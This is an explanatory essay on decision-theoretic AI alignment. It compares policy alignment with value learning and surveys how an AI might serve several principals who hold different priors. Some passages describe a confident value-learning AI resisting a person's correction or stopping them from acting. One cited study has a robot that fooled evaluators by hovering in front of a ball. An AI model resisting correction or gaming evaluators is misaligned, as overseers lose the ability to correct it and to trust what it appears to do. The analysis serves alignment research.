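Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world s. This is how good the person expects things to be if the AI is one that does a whenever it knows e.

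The more usual goal is value learning, in which an AI works out what the person wants and then pursues it using its own beliefs. An updateless AI of this kind maximises

Σ P_R(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s)

where P_R is the AI's own prior. Demski assumes that both AIs know U_H exactly, so they can disagree only because they use different probabilities.

The person doesn't need to know e, because they judge a rule in advance, as an updateless agent judges a policy.

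### Where the two kinds of AI disagree

Suppose an AI has the first million digits of pi in memory from the start, and the person it serves knows no more than a hundred. Omega asks the AI to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit that only the AI knows, and the digit is even. The AI's prior includes this fact, so a value-learning AI refuses to pay. Under the person's prior, the digit could be odd or even, so the person wants the AI to pay, and a policy-aligned AI does. If Omega asks the person instead, the value-learning AI may try to stop them from paying.

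A commenter thought the AI should stop the person, since it knows they will lose money. Demski conceded that the example wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects paying Omega in general, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the money, and $10 otherwise. Omega's program is simple, but it can predict the AI because it uses a stronger logic. The AI's initial database includes a proof of what Omega does. The value-learning AI therefore treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes everything, which gets it $10. A person who hasn't seen the proof may expect an AI that takes half to get $500, and so prefer that policy.

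The commenter replied that a proof of Omega's prediction also settles what the AI will do, so the AI has nothing left to decide. Without the proof in its prior, a value-learning AI with a good decision theory would get the $500 too. Demski answered that the AI might not realise the proof has anything to do with its own choice, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. Removing the proof would work only if the AI still knew enough to understand the game. Demski calls this the problem of building a "thin prior", and suspects that human beliefs are about thin enough.

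If so, nobody would need to construct the kind of logical prior that Slepnev and Christiano attempted. But the solution depends on what the person knows. Someone who had memorised the digit would want the AI to refuse, and an AI that served them would lose the $10,000 in the odd-digit branch.

In Demski's other main case, which needs neither Omega nor any cross-branch dependence, an AI and a person have very different priors. Given the evidence so far, the AI thinks a plan will help and the person thinks it will be a disaster, and they have no time to test who is right. Suppose the plan gains 100 units of utility if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails. The AI gives it a 99 per cent chance of working, so it expects a gain of 89. The person thinks such plans work only half the time, even when the AI is this confident, which gives an expected loss of 450. The value-learning AI carries out the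 plan, but the policy-aligned AI doesn't.

Demski accepts that a value-learning AI might have set up safeguards against such a situation, because people want a say in big decisions about their future. But if the situation arises anyway, a value-learning AI that is sure of itself can treat the person's opposition as a mistake and resist it. A policy-aligned AI can think its plan is good and still give way if it concludes that the person would want it to accept correction on principle, though Demski doesn't claim that it would always conclude this.

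### Why choices don't separate beliefs from values

Value learning also requires the AI to separate what a person wants from what they believe. The person's choices don't contain enough information to do this, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose there are two possible worlds, Earth and Lizard World, and two descriptions of the same person.

| | Sceptical description | Indifferent description |
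|---|---|---|
| Probability of Earth | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of one benefit on Earth | 1 | 1.8 |
| Probability of Lizard World | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of one benefit in Lizard World | 1 | 0.2 |

Under the sceptical description, the person cares equally about both worlds but doubts that Lizard World is real. Under the indifferent description, they think Lizard World is quite likely to be real but don't much care what happens there. An act that produces x benefits on Earth and y in Lizard World is worth 0.9x + 0.1y either way, so the person makes the same choices.

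Suppose a value-learning AI's own prior gives each world 0.5, and it must choose between one benefit on Earth and three in Lizard World. The person prefers the benefit on Earth, by 0.9 to 0.3. If the AI has adopted the sceptical description, it combines those values with its own probabilities and prefers Lizard World, by 1.5 to 0.5. With the indifferent description, it prefers Earth. The person's choices don't determine which description the AI should use. A policy-aligned AI doesn't have to choose a description, because it needs only the products of probability and value.

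Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker found a related result in a theory where an agent ranks statements by its expected utility if they are true. One can replace each world's probability and utility with

P′(w) = P(w) · (cU(w) + d) and U′(w) = (aU(w) + b) / (cU(w) + d)

without changing the ranking of any statements. The constants must make the new probabilities positive and add up to one, and ad must be greater than bc. For example, take a good world worth 1 and a bad world worth −1, with a probability of 0.5 each. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the good world gets a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, and the bad one gets 0.25 and −2. Demski concludes that it may not make sense to speak of a person's true utility function apart from their probabilities.

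The commenter objected that the two seem clearly different in real life, for instance because new information changes probabilities but not ideal utilities. This difference doesn't help an AI that sees only a person's choices. Evidence twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World doubles Earth's relative weight under both descriptions in the table, so the person's later choices are also the same under both. The AI could ask the person how likely they think Lizard World is, but then it would be relying on what they say they believe.

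### Are human beliefs good enough?

Demski argues that an AI that adopted a person's prior would not necessarily repeat the mistakes in that person's beliefs. Most of the time, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated, and a policy-aligned AI would do the same with the person's prior. If the person trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than their own, they would want the AI to rely on the algorithm's beliefs, so the AI would use them.

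The commenter tested this with a lottery, arguing that an AI that knows the winning numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them should surely buy the ticket. Demski replied that the person will want the AI to buy it if they think it is reliable about lottery tickets, but not if they think it is prone to delusions about them. In a real lottery the person wouldn't need much trust, because if a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, they should want the AI to buy it as long as such claims are right more than once in 500,000 times. But the risky plan described earlier is worth trying only if it has more than a 91 per cent chance of working, so the AI would need to have earned far more trust.

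The commenter would be happy with an AI that somehow had a perfect prior and the right utility function, even if nobody could verify either. Demski thinks people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably shut it down. He wants an AI that people have a good argument for trusting. That goal is more useful to the AI's makers, because they can't check its prior against the truth.

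Another reader strongly objected to a helper that does what they would prefer it to do, because they could simply give such a machine orders, and the point of a more intelligent one is that it can think of things they can't. Demski replied that the AI could still search through far more plans than a person could, judge them by the person's probabilities and values, and report the best one. Someone else doubted this, because before hearing the answer, the person may think any particular string of words is unlikely to be right, and so not want the AI to say it. Letting the AI treat "tell me the right answer" as a single act would avoid this problem, but the same move would let it treat "do the right thing" as a single act, which would bring back the dangers Demski wanted to avoid. Demski offered to try to write a proof that the AI could find and report the best plan.

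Real people's beliefs are also inconsistent, so the AI would have to decide which of them are errors. Value learning has a similar problem with desires. Stuart Armstrong showed that an observer can attribute any values to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality. Even policy alignment, which doesn't need to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities, has to separate both from the person's mistakes. The AI may also base its choices on data that no person could understand, and it is then unclear what the person's probabilities imply about those choices.

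Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was too unsure of the right prior to want an AI to adopt Dai's own uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each world is, a more intelligent AI should work out the correct ones. If they express how much a person cares about each world, the AI should perhaps learn them from the person. Demski replied that an AI whose prior gives weight to such doubts would already favour changing course in response to good philosophical arguments, and might spend a lot of effort looking for them. But Demski was only partly convinced by updateless decision theory, and wasn't sure that a person's prior contains anything worth locking in forever.

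One reader suggested a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when they lead it too far from what the person would approve. That seems sensible when there is time to ask. In Demski's case of the disputed plan there isn't time, so the AI would still need a rule for acting without an answer.

### When nobody knows which prior is the human one

By 2024, Demski was arguing that an AI should be able to update on which prior is right. Suppose researchers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and only a very capable AI can find out which is correct. If P₁ is correct, an AI that always gives the two candidates equal weight might do something catastrophic by human standards.

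A commenter didn't see why an updateless AI would need to change its prior to deal with its uncertainty. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. If the AI has time, it will do the calculation and open the right envelope. If it doesn't, it will open neither, because opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. In this example, the AI can deal with its uncertainty without changing its prior.

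Demski agreed that some cases work like this, and used the AI whose makers value either puppies or rainbows to show which ones. If the makers care only about what the AI does in their own branch, and puppies and rainbows are again worth 90 and 100, the AI's policies have these values:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
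| Make whatever the makers don't value | 0 |
| Make whatever the makers value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

The updateless AI therefore finds out what its makers value and gives it to them. It goes wrong only if they also care about the other branch, because then the best policy can be to make rainbows everywhere. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

Candidates for the human prior can be nosy in the same way. Suppose a plan loses 1,000 if P₁ is the human prior and gains 3,000 if P₂ is. P₂ might also give a lot of weight to a world like Lizard World, whose inhabitants would pay another 3,000 if the AI's policy were to carry out the plan even after learning that P₁ is correct.

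| Policy | Value if P₂ is not nosy | Value if P₂ is nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry out the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Carry it out only if P₂ is the human prior | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Carry it out whichever is the human prior | 1,000 | 2,500 |

If P₂ isn't nosy, the AI investigates and acts on the result. If P₂ is nosy, the AI carries out the plan even after proving that people hold P₁ and would consider the plan a disaster. An AI that updated on this proof would drop P₂ and not carry out the plan.

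The commenter wasn't sure that nosy hypotheses made sense. In the envelope example, under such a hypothesis, the left envelope would have to contain $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski replied that a utility function can assign value to mathematical facts or to the results of computations, and some computations in one world are good models of another. He added that the argument works even if these hypotheses don't make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to exclude without learning.

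The envelope example shows that uncertainty about the human prior is often harmless. But the makers would have to be sure that no heavily weighted candidate was nosy, and they might not be able to tell by inspecting them. Letting the AI update on which prior is correct is safer in this respect, but the AI then needs a way to recognise the correct one. Demski has suggested aiming for the prior that people would endorse on reflection rather than the one their behaviour reveals. This answers the complaint about poor human beliefs better than the original proposal did, but it is harder to turn into a procedure.

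### Attempts to learn or model human beliefs

Nobody has built an AI system that acts updatelessly on a prior learned from people. Some researchers have worked on parts of the problem, mostly for AI systems that update.

In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to use people's priors in machine learning. A neural network's training method favours some of the rules that fit its data over others, which gives the network a kind of prior. Christiano thought this prior was strange and could make networks generalise in undesirable ways. Under the proposal, the AI searches for a text Z, such as a few pages of background claims and rules of thumb, that maximises

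log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Here Prior(Z) is the probability people give to the text before they see the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to outcome y in case x if they assumed the text was true. The sum runs over past cases. There may be billions, so a neural network learns to predict people's judgements from a sample. A text with a prior of 1 in 1,000 scores higher than one with a prior of 1 in 2 if it makes the past outcomes more than 500 times as probable as the other does.

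Christiano suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library and having AI systems debate what it implies, so that the method could go beyond what people can work out for themselves. He didn't claim to have shown that any of this was feasible. A reader asked how a system that starts with an untrustworthy prior could learn a trustworthy one, since anyone able to manipulate the system could manipulate what it learned. Even if the method worked, it would produce the beliefs people would hold after taking the data into account, so an updateless AI's makers would still have to decide how much of that data its standpoint should include.

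More recent studies concern what people believe about the AI itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems, people compare pairs of behaviours and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that these preferences depend on how capable people think the system is. For example, a person who expects the system to make driving mistakes will prefer that it take a longer route over a short road along a cliff, even though the short road is best for a perfect driver.

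They prove a limit on the harm in a simple setting with error-free comparisons. If a person misjudges the value of one act by δ, and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best result that any labelling of the same examples could give. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 10.

Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents to cross a small grid with cliffs. When an agent's actions were random half the time, training on preferences based on the correct amount of randomness gave an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences based on the assumption of perfect control. But when actions were random a tenth of the time, the accurate belief gave a worse score than assuming perfect control, 1.47 against 3.11.

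In one experiment, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw no introductory video. They then compared pairs of clips, choosing between a faster drive and a more cautious one. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. This is modest evidence that human feedback reflects both what people want and what they believe.

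Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative samples of the system's behaviour to make their beliefs more accurate. They warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate people by hiding the system's failures. A policy-aligned AI could create a similar problem if it explained its plans until people approved, because it would then be aligned to something it could manipulate, as the commenter on *Policy Alignment* put it.

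Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, would leave people's beliefs as they are and correct for them afterwards. In their example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because people watching on video thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly. If the trainers know what those people believed, they can infer that people value grasping and reward the robot only when it actually grasps the ball. This is a form of value learning, since it separates what people want from what they believe and then applies those wants to the facts.

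To do this, the trainers need a model of the evaluators' beliefs, and the evaluators' judgements must vary enough. Suppose the evaluators believe that the ball is both held and undamaged in every video they see, and give each video 5 points. The trainers can't tell whether holding the ball is worth 4 points and keeping it undamaged 1, or the reverse, so they don't know how to score a robot that holds the ball but damages it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluators sometimes believe they see.

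Their paper is entirely theoretical. They suggest building the belief model from a large AI model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. The model would have to miss the same things people miss, and they call this the most speculative part of the proposal.

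## What if the people an AI system serves have different priors?

Policy alignment gives an AI one person's prior, but most AI systems serve many people, who may disagree about the facts as well as what they want. The developers could try to merge everyone's beliefs into one prior and their wishes into one utility function, but economists have known for decades that this is hard to do without ignoring somebody.

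### One utility function is easier than one prior

If people share the same beliefs, there is a well-known way to combine their wishes. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all agree on the probability of every outcome. Harsanyi also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that, apart from a constant that affects no choice, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members':

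U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

An AI that served such people could use their common prior, and they would only have to agree on the weights.

This no longer works when the priors differ. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) studies groups whose members have different enough beliefs and wishes. If such a group has a single prior and a single utility function, and prefers whatever all its members strictly prefer, it must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also side with any member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no group preference meets all the requirements.

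To see why, suppose the AI serves two people, Alice and Bob (not the Alice who played Chicken). Some of the AI's choices may matter only to Alice. Bob is indifferent about these, so the group should rank them as Alice does, which requires her probabilities. Other choices may matter only to Bob, and these require his. One prior can't match both, so the group has to give either Alice or Bob a weight of zero.

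When people's beliefs are vague, a planner can respect everyone only in some cases. Suppose Alice thinks any probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and Bob thinks the same of any between 0.5 and 0.7. If neither favours any figure within their range, a planner can respect both by staying between 0.5 and 0.6. But people usually find some figures more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that the planner must then ignore somebody unless there is a prior that everyone considers most plausible. If Alice's best guess is 0.55 and Bob's is 0.56, the planner must ignore one of them even though their ranges overlap.

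### A duel that both sides want

All these results require the group to follow its members when they agree, which sounds hard to object to. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object to it with a duel. Two gentlemen may fight at dawn, and either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each also believes that he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so by his own beliefs the duel is worth

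0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10

and both want to fight. But their chances of winning can't both be 85 per cent. Each should fight only if his chance is above five sixths, and no single belief about the duel satisfies both. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious and gives an example that doesn't involve a fight. Everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its modern neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and would welcome that. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge should not count their agreement as a reason to build it.

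Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's choices between pairs of answers, could easily miss the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this process as a kind of voting. Most of the methods it covers use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. If the citizens of the small country compared an answer that recommends the bridge with one that doesn't, the data would show unanimous approval but not the reasons for it. Recent work of this kind mostly combines people's preferences and seldom their beliefs.

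### Letting each person's prior count for that person

Someone who wants to keep the rule about unanimous preferences can give up the single prior instead. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that shared preferences dwindle rapidly as an AI serves more people, so alignment has to be a negotiation among its principals, the people or organisations it acts for. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) worked out what such a negotiation should lead to if the principals have different priors.

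Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the policies by their own prior. With two principals, such a policy π must maximise

w₁ · E₁[U₁; π] + w₂ · E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights that add up to one, where E₁ is an expected value by the first principal's prior and E₂ by the second's. As with V(π), one can sort this sum by what the AI observes. Having observed o, the AI should pick the act a that maximises

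w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal's prior gave to everything the AI has observed, given the AI's actions. This factor made no difference for a single agent without cross-branch dependence. With two principals, the ratio of their factors shifts the AI's priorities towards whichever principal predicted the observations better. If the priors are the same, the factors cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

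In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the result with a cake. A robot can give all of it to Alice or Bob, or half to each. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it and half a cake is worth 20. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1.

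| | Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake is red | 0.9, 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Cake is green | 0.1, 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| Weights stay equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The robot therefore gives the whole cake to the person who guessed the colour. Beforehand, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from halving it. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights could give both of them 27. A robot that used the average of the two priors would also trust Alice's beliefs more after seeing a red cake, but it would still care equally about Alice and Bob, so it would cut the cake in half.

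The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's priors and the AI's policy, and that they still disagree after learning what they can from each other. It also assumes that the AI remembers everything, can choose at random between policies at the start, and acts without further interference. Critch assumes a clear boundary between the AI and its environment, and leaves unfinished the work on problems like Newcomb's, where others can copy or simulate the AI. If the outcome in one branch depended on what the AI would do in another, the AI could still use the first formula to compare whole policies, but it couldn't use the second to choose one act at a time.

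The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal too, and equal weights aren't always fair. Suppose Bob thinks red and green equally likely, while Alice still gives red 0.9. If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight is about 0.64, too little for her to get the whole cake, so the robot halves it. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 she would get if the robot always halved the cake. She could do better by pretending to share Bob's prior, since the robot would then always halve it. Critch recognises that a principal may do worse than without the deal and that principals may misreport their beliefs.

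### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Once the cake turns out to be red, Alice and Bob no longer disagree about anything, but Bob gets no cake. Bob is much like an agent that has paid Omega after tails. An AI that committed to the deal from the start will still hold Bob to it.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this with a simulated agent on a small grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and was certain that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought that each move fails a fifth of the time. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight straight successes, which were about six times as probable under the first principal's prior as under the second's, it turned towards goal 1. The second principal's estimate of their future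 reward then fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues note that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation.

That temptation affects the deal from the beginning. If Bob can force an even split after losing but Alice can't, Alice expects only 18 and should refuse to sign. If both can, they end up halving the cake whatever its colour. So each can expect the extra 7 units only if neither can stop or change the AI.

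Such an AI could leave one side with almost nothing because of observations that nobody cares about. Suppose Alice is certain a routine event happens 60 per cent of the time, Bob is certain it happens 50 per cent of the time, and Alice is right. After 100 typical observations, the weights favour Alice by about 7.5 to 1, and after 1,000 by more than 500 million to 1. This is fair if Bob meant to bet everything on the 50 per cent, but few people who share an AI would think they were making such a bet.

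The bet itself was also questionable. The winner gets 30 and the loser nothing, while halving the cake gives them 40 in total, so the bet wastes 10 units whatever the colour. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but point out that when a trade is based on incompatible beliefs, someone may be mistaken. They count a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice should want it only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

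### Pooling beliefs first

If bets of this kind are a bad reason for a policy, the principals could settle on a common prior before they choose one. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show how to do this by weakening the unanimity rule so that it applies only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members', as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its prior is a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, each duellist has a 50 per cent chance of winning under the group's prior. That makes the duel worth −2 to each, so the group prefers that they don't fight.

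But averaging can throw away what people know. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each is then asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Both drew white, and because white balls are rare, each thinks the other probably didn't and answers 0.1. The average is also 0.1. But anyone who knows the setup and hears both answers can tell that both balls were white, so the right answer is 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the rule that leads to averaging. The rule can contradict what everybody would prefer after pooling their private information, and a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply it could have pooled that information instead.

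It is therefore better for people to share their reasons before anyone averages their conclusions. An AI could help with this or get in the way. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns against systems that hide disagreement by telling each user what they already think, and points out that people partly disagree about which facts matter. Sharing reasons also has limits. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that two agents with a common prior can probably come within ε of agreeing after a number of messages proportional to 1/ε², however many possibilities they are considering, so getting ten times closer may take a hundred times as many messages. But the proof assumes a common prior, which the paper considers unlikely even between two humans.

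If Alice and Bob have told each other everything and still disagree, averaging their priors may produce one that neither finds reasonable. This is a particular worry for an updateless AI, because it will go on using that prior. Suppose Bob gives Lizard World a probability of one half and Alice gives it practically none. The AI will then use a probability of about a quarter when it acts for either of them. Critch's formula instead counts the lizards' rewards only towards Bob's utility, weighted by Bob's prior. Those rewards may still influence what the AI does, but they don't affect how it assesses Alice's interests.

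A more cautious method keeps several priors for the group. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), the group prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good by every prior in a set, and one proposed condition requires the set to include all combinations of the members' plausible priors. This avoids choosing an average but often gives no answer. For example, if Alice and Bob disagree about the risky plan as the AI and the person did earlier, the plan is worth 89 by her prior and −450 by his. The group can't rank it against doing nothing, so the AI needs a default, and whoever sets that default decides whether the plan goes ahead.

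### Waiting until people agree

The principals could also delay the commitment until evidence has brought their beliefs together. QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist made nearly the same forecasts after 600 tosses. If they had shared an AI from the start with equal weights, its weights would by then have favoured the optimist by about 59 to 1, because the optimist's prior had predicted the tosses that much better. If they instead set up the AI after the 600 tosses, with equal weights, neither would have much to win from the other. Waiting protects the sceptic from a bad bet, but both lose whatever the AI could have done for them in the meantime.

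People who agree about the present may still disagree about what an updateless AI should do. Ada and Ben, whose priors gave heads 0.5 and 0.005, agreed about everything once they had seen the coin land tails. Suppose they wait until then to set up a joint AI, and Omega asks it for $100. If the AI chooses its policy using the beliefs they now share, it has updated on the toss and refuses. If it uses their original priors instead, they disagree again, because paying is the better policy under Ada's prior and refusing is better under Ben's.

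Before the toss, Ada and Ben could have had the AI promise to pay Omega out of Ada's money and give Ada the whole prize. By Ada's prior, that promise was worth $4,950, and it cost Ben nothing. After tails, an AI that uses their shared beliefs calculates that paying would only lose Ada $100.
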